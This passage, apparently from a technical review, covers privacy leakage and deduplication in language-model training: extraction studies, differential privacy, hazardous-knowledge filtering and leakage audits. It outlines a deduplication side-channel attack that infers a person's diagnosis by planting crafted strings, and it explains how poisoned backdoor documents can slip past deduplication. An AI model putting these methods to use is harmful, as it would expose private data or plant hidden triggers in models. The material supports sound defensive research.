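The table also suggests roughly what removing every repeat could achieve. If every address had occurred once and leaked at the rate for single occurrences, the 63 runs would have recovered about 144 addresses, roughly 13 times fewer than they did. This estimate is uncertain, partly because it rests on three recovered addresses. Frequent addresses may also be easier to guess. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model can produce a real one without having memorized it. Makhlouf and colleagues count these cases as leaks because they still expose a real person's contact details.

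The attacks required no knowledge of the training data. With blank headers, the 6-billion-parameter model produced an average of 374 real addresses per run, almost as many as with the openings of real emails. Models also generate many fake addresses. In one set of runs, a 1.3-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses, only 27 of which matched the Enron data. Counting every such string would therefore greatly overstate the leak.

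### Attackers who already know something

An attacker who wants a particular person's details may already have some of them, for example from a public profile or an earlier data breach. Wei and colleagues measured how much this helps, using the fictional biographies they planted in Hubble's training data. On the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, attacks were close to 100% accurate for biographies that appeared only 16 times if the attacker knew most of the other facts in the biography, but much less accurate if the attacker knew only the name. Attacks seeking real biographical details from court judgments also worked best when the attacker had the most information.

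The models also memorized occupations, email addresses, identification codes and other kinds of detail differently. A model can therefore reveal one fact from a document but not another, so an auditor who tests only phone numbers learns little about other kinds of detail.

Models leaked some information that the text only implied. Wei and colleagues planted conversations in the training data under random usernames, with each speaker playing a character who had certain interests and habits. When a conversation had 64 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model matched a character description to the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models did little better than chance at the reverse task, choosing the right description from ten for a given username. Deleting explicit personal statements from such conversations might not prevent a model from linking a description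 to a username.

### Repeated records in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset, such as a company's support messages. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 records, each containing an email address or phone number, to about 75,000 training examples. They divided the records into six groups, with between 1 and 50 copies of each record depending on the group, and trained four models for three passes over the data. They then gave each model the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the model's output contained that address or number.

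| Copies | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each group contained different secrets, so some might have been easier to learn than others. To rule this out, the researchers trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at five copy counts. The share of secrets extracted rose from 0% at one copy to 36% at five, 90% at ten and 98% at 50.

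The repeats in this experiment were exact copies of whole records, which deduplication can easily remove. The top row therefore shows what the models would leak after perfect deduplication, but only under one set of training settings. Noor and colleagues also trained each model with settings chosen because they gave good results on its tasks. With these settings, the share of secrets extracted from single copies was 0.3% for Llama, 4.4% for VaultGemma, 7.4% for Gemma 2 and 30% for Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 figure varied widely between runs, but the same model had leaked nothing from single copies under the first settings.

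These rates are probably higher than an ordinary attack would achieve, because the attacker had the exact text that preceded each secret and the training tasks included producing personal details on request. Even so, a developer who fine-tunes on private records can't assume that removing duplicates is enough to protect them.

### Details that occur once

Some early evidence that models leak rare text came from the 2020 attack on GPT-2, which used a measure called k-eidetic memorization. *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) describes this measure. A string is k-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training documents. The measure doesn't count repeats within a document. The random-looking strings recovered from GPT-2 were all repeated within a document, so they are poor evidence about text that a model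 sees only once.

Newer work suggests that text appearing only once in a large pretraining corpus seldom leaks word for word, but is not completely safe. In the Enron study, 3 of the 1,806 email addresses and 8 of the 564 phone numbers that appeared only once were leaked. Some of the phone numbers may have been lucky guesses, since office numbers often share their first six digits, leaving only 10,000 possible endings. Kandpal and colleagues found that membership inference can also detect some text that appears only once.

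Records that appear only once are at greater risk in fine-tuning, because the model usually makes several passes over a small dataset and little training follows in which it could forget them.

Leybzon tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a heavily deduplicated corpus. Given the first 32 tokens of about 1.2 million documents, the final model correctly produced the next 32 in 2.19% of cases. Contact information was disproportionately common among these completions, although another language model assigned the categories and made some mistakes. Many examples followed a template. The results show that contact details can remain easy to extract after deduplication. They do not show that the model learned those details from one occurrence, because the sampled openings could have had copies elsewhere in the corpus.

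A correct completion also doesn't prove that the model saw the passage. Liu and colleagues found that a model could complete many sequences removed from its training data, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found the same.

### Why duplicates weaken differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the finished model. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one record. A training method $M$ is ε-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

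$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, because access to the model can raise an attacker's odds that a given record was in the training data by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. DP-SGD, the standard method, calculates each example's effect on the weights separately, shrinks any effect above a set size and adds random noise to the total.

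This limit applies to one record at a time. If each document is a record and a secret occurs in ten documents, removing the secret changes ten records, and each change can multiply the odds by $e^{\varepsilon}$. A guarantee of ε = 1 per document therefore becomes ε = 10 for the secret. The table shows the effect on attackers who initially believe there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the secret was in the data.

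| Documents containing the secret | ε for the secret | Maximum increase in the odds | Attacker's maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 0.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 times | 13% |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 times | 96% |

These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage may be much lower. But when data appears in ten documents, the guarantee no longer rules out near-certain leakage. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers still need to deduplicate when they use differential privacy. Deduplication doesn't remove the repeats of an address that appears in a thousand different emails.

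#### A model trained this way from the start

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 for each 1,024-token sequence. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and under the guarantee, each copy of a sequence is a separate record. For a sequence that occurs seven times, ε rises to 14, and the maximum factor by which an attacker's odds can increase rises from about 7 to 1.2 million.

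Practical guarantees also allow a small extra probability, called δ, on top of the limit set by ε. VaultGemma's is about 1 in 10 billion for one sequence. For a secret in $k$ sequences, the standard calculation raises it to

$$\delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

With VaultGemma's numbers, this exceeds 1 at 13 sequences, so this calculation gives no guarantee of protection for a secret that occurs in 13 or more. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that in practice the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many.

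Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million randomly chosen training passages, and it completed none of them, even approximately. A random sample contains few highly repeated passages. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, an ordinary model trained with a similar recipe.

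Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't confirm whether, or how often, it included these passages. Some might be predictable enough for the model to produce without having memorized them. But the model also produced the second half of a cryptographic hash, a long string of random-looking characters that it had practically no chance of guessing. The researchers also tried 200 simple prompts such as "Email address of Alice is" and matched two outputs to real people through web searches. These matches justify further tests but are weak evidence of memorization.

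#### Differential privacy in fine-tuning

Noor and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiment with DP-SGD at ε = 5 per example and extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, even from records with 50 copies. For those records, the formal guarantee weakens to ε = 250, which offers no meaningful protection, so DP-SGD protected them much better than it guaranteed. This result doesn't contradict the VaultGemma results, because passages that occur five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times in a 13-trillion-token training mixture. Clipping large gradients without adding noise was much less reliable. At 50 copies, it left extraction at 100% for two models and raised it from 62% to 83% for Gemma 3.

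After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma leaked 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Its privacy guarantee covers only its original training data.

Differential privacy makes models much less accurate. In fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on a three-way reasoning task fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's from 54% to 32%, about the level of guessing. In pretraining, VaultGemma scored 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 of the same size scored 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma's answers were less factually accurate than Gemma 3's on all three sets of topics tested. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because limiting what a model learns from any one record affects useful facts that only one page mentions as well as private phone numbers.

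Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting all of a user's data as one unit when developers know which records belong to whom. This would cover a person who writes a thousand emails, although other people's replies could still quote that person's address. The approach is difficult to apply to web pages because nobody has a list of which pages belong to whom.

### How deduplication can leak

Deduplication can also create a privacy risk, because whether the software keeps one person's text may depend on whether another person's text is in the data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used this to build an attack. The attacker plants a copy of a target text or image where the developer will collect it. If the original is also in the data, the software may delete the copy as a duplicate; otherwise the copy stays and the model trains on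 it. By testing whether the model trained on the copy, the attacker can infer whether the original was in the data.

The attack was tested on small image classifiers. The attacker gave each planted image a wrong label, which made it easy to tell whether the model had trained on it. When the deduplication software deleted every copy of a duplicated image, the attack identified 98% of the targets that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 0.01% of those that were not. Without deduplication, an earlier attack that also planted images identified at most 6.3% at the same false-positive rate.

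When the software instead kept one of the identical images, the planted copy sometimes survived, and the attack identified only 41%. But if the software also removes near-duplicates, attackers can get around this by planting eight images that are each similar to the target but not to one another. All eight survive if the target is absent, and at most one survives if it is present. Planting these images raised the success rate to 90%.

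Debenedetti and colleagues describe a version for text but did not test it. Suppose an attacker knows everything on a medical form except the diagnosis, and the developer removes repeated 50-token passages. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker does the following:

1. Write 50 strings, each containing a different 50-token stretch of the form with that diagnosis filled in.
2. Put the same short opening before each stretch and the same short ending after it, using words that occur nowhere else.
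3. Plant the strings in the data and wait for the developer to train the model.
4. Check how probable the model finds the ending immediately after the opening.

If the diagnosis in the planted strings is correct, every stretch of text between their opening and ending matches the real form, and the deduplication software removes it from those strings. The opening and ending are then next to each other in the training data, and the model learns the combination. If the diagnosis is wrong, the stretches remain and keep the opening and ending apart.

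This dependence also invalidates the usual calculation for differential privacy. In one experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates of one image, deduplicated the data and trained models with DP-SGD. Adding or removing the original changed 256 records, but the calculation assumed it changed only one. When the stated ε was 1, 1.5 or 3, the true value was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. A correct guarantee would have to cover deduplication as well as training.

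They still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in is much riskier. Their attack requires someone to plant data before training and to know almost all of the target already, while an attacker can exploit ordinary duplicates with a few thousand prompts. For private collections, though, a developer should keep the list of removed documents and their copy counts as confidential as the documents.

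Filters that stop a model from outputting training text can leak data in a similar way, because a blocked string must be in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter whose list included 1,000 private encryption keys. They recovered about 90% of the keys with around 340,000 queries on average, even though the model had never trained on them.

### Removing personal details directly

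Since deduplication leaves many repeated details in place, developers also delete personal details or replace them with placeholders. Pattern matching works well for finding details in a standard format, but it misses others. The Enron study searched for ten-digit North American phone numbers, a pattern that would miss most European ones. A search for ordinary email addresses would also miss "jane at example dot com". Names have no fixed format, so finding them usually takes a trained model.

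Models trained to find personal details also make mistakes. When asked to list all the personal details in a passage, the best model in Noor and colleagues' study gave exactly the right answer for 97.7% of the test passages, which were of the same kind as its training examples. Accuracy would probably be lower on unfamiliar web text.

Even a low error rate matters for repeated details. A tool that removes personal data but misses 2% of occurrences would leave about 20 copies of an address that occurs 1,000 times. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting every address the tool finds and searching the whole corpus for exact matches. This search also shows how often each address occurs, which document deduplication does not reveal.

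Deleting an email address also doesn't stop a model from producing it. If the model has the person's name, their employer and the format of the employer's email addresses, it can construct the address.

Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed the training images most vulnerable to membership inference and retrained the model, and other images that had been safe became vulnerable. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, which memorized some people's details only after the researchers had removed other people's. A developer who retrains after a deletion request therefore needs to test whether the new model exposes anyone still in the training data, as well as whether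 it still reveals the deleted details.

### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. A developer who trained on personal data may therefore want to show that the finished model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, set out the test in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), two things must both be insignificantly likely:

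- that someone could directly extract personal data about the people whose data the developer used, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case and review the developer's documentation, which can cover steps to limit the personal data collected, make people harder to identify, prevent extraction and resist attacks.

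The opinion's test sets no maximum copy count or extraction rate, so deduplication can support a claim of anonymity but can't establish it. An average extraction rate near zero would be weak evidence of anonymity if the corpus contained addresses that occur 50 times or more. In the Enron study, blank email headers alone produced hundreds of real addresses, which makes it difficult to argue that the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries was insignificant.

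The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, cover anonymous data in general. They set three criteria, No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three counts as anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

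Under the draft, a person can be identifiable without being named, if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. A biography with the name removed could still identify someone if the birthplace, university and job together fit only one person. Whether data identifies a person can also depend on who holds it, because some holders have more information or better tools. A developer who publishes a model's weights should therefore consider what anyone who downloads them could find out, including people who already know most of the facts about someone in the training data.

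## Whether deduplication keeps dangerous knowledge out

A model that can't recite a hazardous document may still be able to explain its contents. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack needs the steps in the right order and answers to their questions, and rarely needs an author's exact sentences. A model can give that help in its own words and still pass a test that looks for 50-token matches with the training data, so a low extraction rate is weak evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

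Malicious code is a partial exception, because a program that a model reproduces from its training data may be ready to use. Deduplication should reduce this risk just as it reduces other verbatim copying.

### Why removing copies leaves the knowledge in place

Deduplication is designed to leave one copy of most documents. Textbooks, papers and lectures explain many hazardous subjects in different words, so a search for duplicates won't match them. Models can learn a fact from differently worded texts, as the paraphrased biographies in Hubble showed. If all this holds for dangerous subjects, deduplication will do little to keep a model from learning about them.

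The one copy that deduplication leaves is probably a small part of the problem. A model can learn something from one exposure, but a model that knows a subject well has usually learned it from many sources.

Those other sources can be very numerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched about 410 million web pages, which Zyphra had already deduplicated, for biology relevant to weapons. A keyword search followed by a classifier (a model that sorts documents into categories) flagged 0.94% of them, about 3.9 million pages, at a fairly strict setting. Some were surely false alarms, and many would have touched on only a small part of the subject, but deduplication had clearly not made the subject rare.

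How well models combine such sources is less certain. Technical texts share terms and numbers, which should help a model connect them. But a working procedure also depends on the order of its steps and on knowing what to do when a step fails. Hubble's tests with biographies didn't cover either of these.

#### Details that only one source gives

Deduplication could matter much more for rare details. Suppose a technical report is the only source for a setting that a procedure needs to work, and 40 websites host copies of it. Deduplication would cut the model's exposures to that setting from 40 to one. In the Enron study, email addresses that occurred once leaked much less often than those that occurred dozens of times. If technical details behave similarly, a model trained on deduplicated data might explain the general principle but get the setting wrong.

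Fang and colleagues' model also did worse on MMLU when deduplication made heavily copied documents rarer in its training sample. Deduplication might similarly weaken a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject whose best sources are heavily copied, but it would also weaken its knowledge of harmless subjects with heavily copied sources.

This protection is also unreliable, because it disappears if a second author repeats the setting in different words or if the report exists as a web page, a scan and several translations.

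### How deduplication can raise a document's share

When deduplication removes documents, each remaining document makes up a larger share of the corpus. In a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, one copy of a 5,000-token hazardous manual makes up 5 of every billion tokens. If deduplication removes half of the corpus but not the manual, the manual's share doubles to 10 per billion.

The effect on the model depends on what the developer does with the smaller corpus:

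| Training data | Exposures to the manual | Manual's share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus, one pass | 1 | 5 per billion |
| Deduplicated corpus, one pass | 1 | 10 per billion |
| Deduplicated corpus, two passes | 2 | 10 per billion |
| Deduplicated corpus plus 500 billion new tokens on other subjects | 1 | 5 per billion |

With one pass over the smaller corpus, the number of exposures stays the same, but there is less other text to dilute the manual.

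In general, if deduplication removes a fraction $r$ of the corpus and cuts a document from $c$ copies to one, the document's share changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{c\,(1-r)}$$

If deduplication halves the corpus, a document with two copies keeps the same share, and one with ten copies falls to a fifth of its former share. *Olmo 3* reduced its web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, so any page with fewer than four copies gained share, counting by documents. A notorious manual that dozens of sites have copied will therefore lose most of its share, while an obscure technical paper will gain share.

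Doubling a single document's share of the training data probably matters little. Enron email addresses that occurred two or three times leaked hardly more often than those that occurred once. The effect could be larger for a whole subject if thousands of its sources have few copies, because deduplication raises the share of all of them at once. Developers can prevent this by replacing the duplicates with new text on other subjects, or by removing the subject.

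### Filtering by subject

A subject filter classifies documents by what they are about and removes every copy it detects, including the one that deduplication would keep. It can also remove documents on the same subject that share no wording. It is hard to detect dangerous documents without also deleting too much harmless text.

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They took 15,231 research papers on potentially dangerous biology and asked a language model to list technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. After checks, 6,178 terms remained. The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.42% of the web pages. The strictest version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents, while the other version used a classifier as a second stage to decide which ones to remove.

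The keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged there were harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion tokens that included more academic text and practice questions. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

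| Filter | Multiple choice | Each answer scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only, in both stages of training | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only, then keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

In the second column, the model saw all four options. In the third, it rated the probability of each answer without seeing the others, which makes it harder to find the right one by elimination, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their higher multiple-choice scores could reflect remaining knowledge of the filtered topics, general knowledge of biology, or clues in the options. Such clues are common in the full test, where always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had already excluded the 405 questions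 that three other models could answer without reading the question.

The unfiltered model is the most relevant for judging deduplication. Its web pages had no more duplicates than those of the filtered models, but it scored well above chance on both tests. Some of the knowledge behind these results probably came from the academic papers in the second stage of training, which the researchers included partly to raise the score.

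#### Relearning and searching

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 updates, while safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred. The result also suggests that a filter can miss some documents and still be useful, because a model would learn much less from a few stray pages than from 305 million tokens of papers.

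Models trained on filtered data still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker who has the right document, or connects the model to a search engine, can therefore get around much of the protection. Supplying such passages and also training the model further defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

The study covers one subject and one model size, and the models had less training than the best models of that size. Multiple-choice questions measure factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text.

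### What AI companies have reported

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models trained from scratch on the same number of examples, one with filtered data and the other with unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on other subjects didn't fall significantly.

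Chen and colleagues also found that a filter that does well in a test can do poorly in practice. They compared several filters on documents written by a language model, and a large model with written instructions did best. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons-related questions than the model trained without filtering. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

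OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The model's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The further-trained model still did worse than o3, another OpenAI model. This doesn't show how much the filtering contributed, because there was no unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

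#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability with and without cyberattack material in its training. It removed the material from the released model because, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it didn't want a freely available model to extend the limits of what AI can do in this area. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

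Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One likely reason is that writing an attack draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot kept. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, so much of the necessary information was already in the prompt.

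The timing of the cuts may also have limited their effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training after the original pretraining. Maier writes that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for solving them.) If Maier is right, anything K3 had learned about attacks in its original training would have remained.

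These results measure the effect of removing a subject, but none of them come from comparing models trained on a deduplicated corpus and on the original. Isolating the effect of deduplication on dangerous capabilities would require four models, one for each combination of deduplication and subject filtering, all trained for the same number of passes over their data. Testing them on common and rare facts would show whether removing copies affects only the rare ones.

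### Using duplicate clusters to extend a filter

Deduplication is a poor way to remove a subject, but its clusters can make a subject filter more thorough. If the filter flags one document in a cluster, the builder can remove the others too. This helps mainly with near-duplicates, because a missing paragraph or a changed heading can move a document from just above the filter's threshold to just below it. Any consistent filter will already treat exact copies alike.

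Suppose a corpus contains five versions of a hazardous document, and the filter recognizes four of them.

| Procedure | Chance that a version survives |
|---|---|
| Filter first, then deduplicate | 100% |
| Deduplicate first, keep a random version, then filter | 20% |
| Filter all versions, then remove any cluster with a flagged document | 0% |

If a filter recognizes four of five versions of a dangerous document and removes them before deduplication, the deduplication software will find no duplicates of the fifth. A builder who wants to use clusters of duplicates therefore has to identify them before deleting anything.

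Removing a whole cluster when one document is flagged also spreads the filter's mistakes. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one document in 63% of harmless clusters with 100 members. Long chains of matches can also put unrelated pages in the same cluster. A safer rule for large clusters is to remove only the flagged document and its closest matches, or to require several flags before removing the whole cluster.

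This approach doesn't work well for reformatted copies, which usually end up in different clusters. Flagging a web page won't flag a scan or translation of it, so the filter has to detect each one separately. Scanning errors affect keyword matching less than duplicate matching. If a scan has errors in 5% of its words and the original contained ten one-word terms from the list, at least two will almost certainly still match. Translations are harder to detect because an English list will miss most terms in a German document, though it can still match names and abbreviations that are the same in both languages.

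O'Brien and colleagues had only scientific papers as expert-labelled examples, so to help their classifier recognise such content in other forms, they had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and trained the classifier on those as well. Someone building a filter could do the same with translations and poor scans. A list of the documents a filter removed would itself be a guide to hazardous material, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't publish theirs.

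### Planted documents

An attacker can also plant documents in a corpus to make a model behave harmfully. One such attack creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of planted documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant, even though the largest corpus was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

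This seems to conflict with the dilution that Wei and colleagues measured, since the planted documents made up a much smaller share of the larger corpora. But Souly and colleagues' main experiments increased model size along with corpus size, and larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text, which may have roughly offset the dilution. A backdoor is also simpler to learn than a long passage. Whatever the explanation, developers can't assume that a large corpus will make a small number of planted documents harmless.

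Whether deduplication would catch the documents depends on how the attacker writes them. If they are identical, exact deduplication will leave only one, which is unlikely to be enough for the attack to work. If they share most of their wording, MinHash should remove nearly all of them. But an attacker can put the same short trigger into documents that otherwise have nothing in common, so they share no 50-token passage and their Jaccard similarity is close to zero.

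Even an attacker who wants to teach a model a longer text can avoid detection by replacing about half the tokens in each version with random ones, as Liu and colleagues did in their experiment. If the replacements are independent, the probability that a given five-token sequence survives in both of two versions is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%, so neither MinHash nor a search for repeated passages would normally match the two.

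A subject filter may also miss planted documents, because a backdoor doesn't require text about a dangerous subject. Searching for rare phrases that recur in unrelated documents would suit this kind of attack better, but it would also flag many product codes, usernames and obscure place names.

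## How to test a trained model for leakage

Deduplication doesn't remove every risk, so a developer has to test the trained model as well as the corpus. The best tests require the training data and the model's token probabilities, which developers have but outsiders often lack.

### Choosing passages

A random sample of the corpus will contain very few of the passages most likely to leak. It is better to sort passages into bands by copy count, such as 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15 copies, and draw the same number from each. If an auditor tests 1,000 passages from a band and none leak, they can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the band would leak. With 100 passages, they can only say that less than 3% would.

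The auditor needs to know how many copies of each passage existed before and after deduplication. If deduplication worked, passages that once had 100 copies should leak about as rarely as passages that always had one. If leakage clearly rises with the original number of copies, that suggests the software missed some, although heavily copied text may also leak more because it is easier to predict.

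The auditor should test all of any text that would do serious harm if it leaked, such as private letters or licensed books, instead of a sample. Cooper and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of books. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, using 50 tokens at each position as the prompt and the next 50 as the continuation. They overlapped the passages because they didn't know where the training software had divided the text.

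Prompt length can greatly affect the result. The study could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. An audit should therefore include several prompt lengths.

### Adding canaries and controls

Developers have to plant canaries before training. They can plant copies before deduplication to test whether the software removes them, and plant a randomly chosen number of copies of each canary after deduplication to measure how quickly the model memorizes text that stays in the corpus.

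Random strings make simple canaries, but they don't resemble ordinary documents such as letters or reports. *FictionalQA* (2025) instead uses made-up documents written in an ordinary style. Models could complete almost none of them before training. After training on some of the documents, they still completed almost none of the others, so a correct completion was good evidence of memorization.

Canaries show how much a model memorizes at each copy count, but not whether it memorized a particular real letter. An auditor can test that only with matched controls, which are similar texts that the model wasn't trained on. Wikipedia articles written after the training cutoff can serve as controls for older ones. A developer who trains a model on a company's emails can set some aside beforehand as controls.

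Copies removed by deduplication are unsuitable as controls, because the model trained on the copy that stayed. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues apply the same reasoning to near-duplicates, counting a passage as training text if the corpus contains any version of it within a chosen number of edits. An auditor therefore has to search for near-duplicates as well as exact copies before treating a passage as unseen.

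This definition matters for experiments like that of Liu and colleagues, whose model completed many passages even after they deleted every exact copy from the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* describes a similar test with 1,000 deleted passages. Cooper and colleagues argue that such results don't undermine extraction as evidence of memorization, because the model may have trained on near-duplicates of the deleted passages. Completions dropped sharply when Liu and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, which supports this argument, although their filter removed other text that would have helped the model predict the passages.

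### Calculating the risk of each passage

The usual test uses greedy decoding and gives only a yes or no for each passage. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* proposes calculating the probability of the continuation instead, without generating any text. The auditor runs the model once on the prompt and the correct continuation together, then multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the continuation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) note in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that this is also faster than generating the continuation one token at a time.

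The calculation of a continuation's probability should use the same sampling settings as the deployed model. For example, many tests assume the model samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a continuation that requires a lower-ranked token has a probability of zero.

If a continuation has probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

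$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a probability of 0.001, a 99% chance of seeing the continuation requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}603$$

attempts. Although it appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000.

| Probability of the continuation | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
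| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The auditor has to decide how many attempts are realistic. One person might try a prompt ten times, while an automated attack could try it 100,000 times. Attempts also add up across ordinary users. If a million people each enter the same famous opening line once, a continuation with a probability of 0.001 will appear about 1,000 times.

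An outsider who can't read the model's probabilities has to estimate them by sampling. If a continuation doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, the outsider can rule out only probabilities above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

### Setting a threshold from the controls

Some text is simply easy to predict, so Cooper and colleagues' calibrated test uses the controls to decide how high a probability has to be to count as memorization:

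1. Choose the passages to test and $N$ controls by the same rules, so that they match in source, format and length.
2. Fix the prompts, the sampling settings and an acceptable false-positive rate, $\alpha$, before looking at any results.
3. Calculate the probability of each control's continuation and rank the controls from highest to lowest.
4. Use the probability of the control in position $K = \lfloor \alpha(N+1) \rfloor$ as the threshold.
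5. Calculate the probability of each test passage's continuation in the same way, and count the passage as memorized only if it exceeds the threshold.

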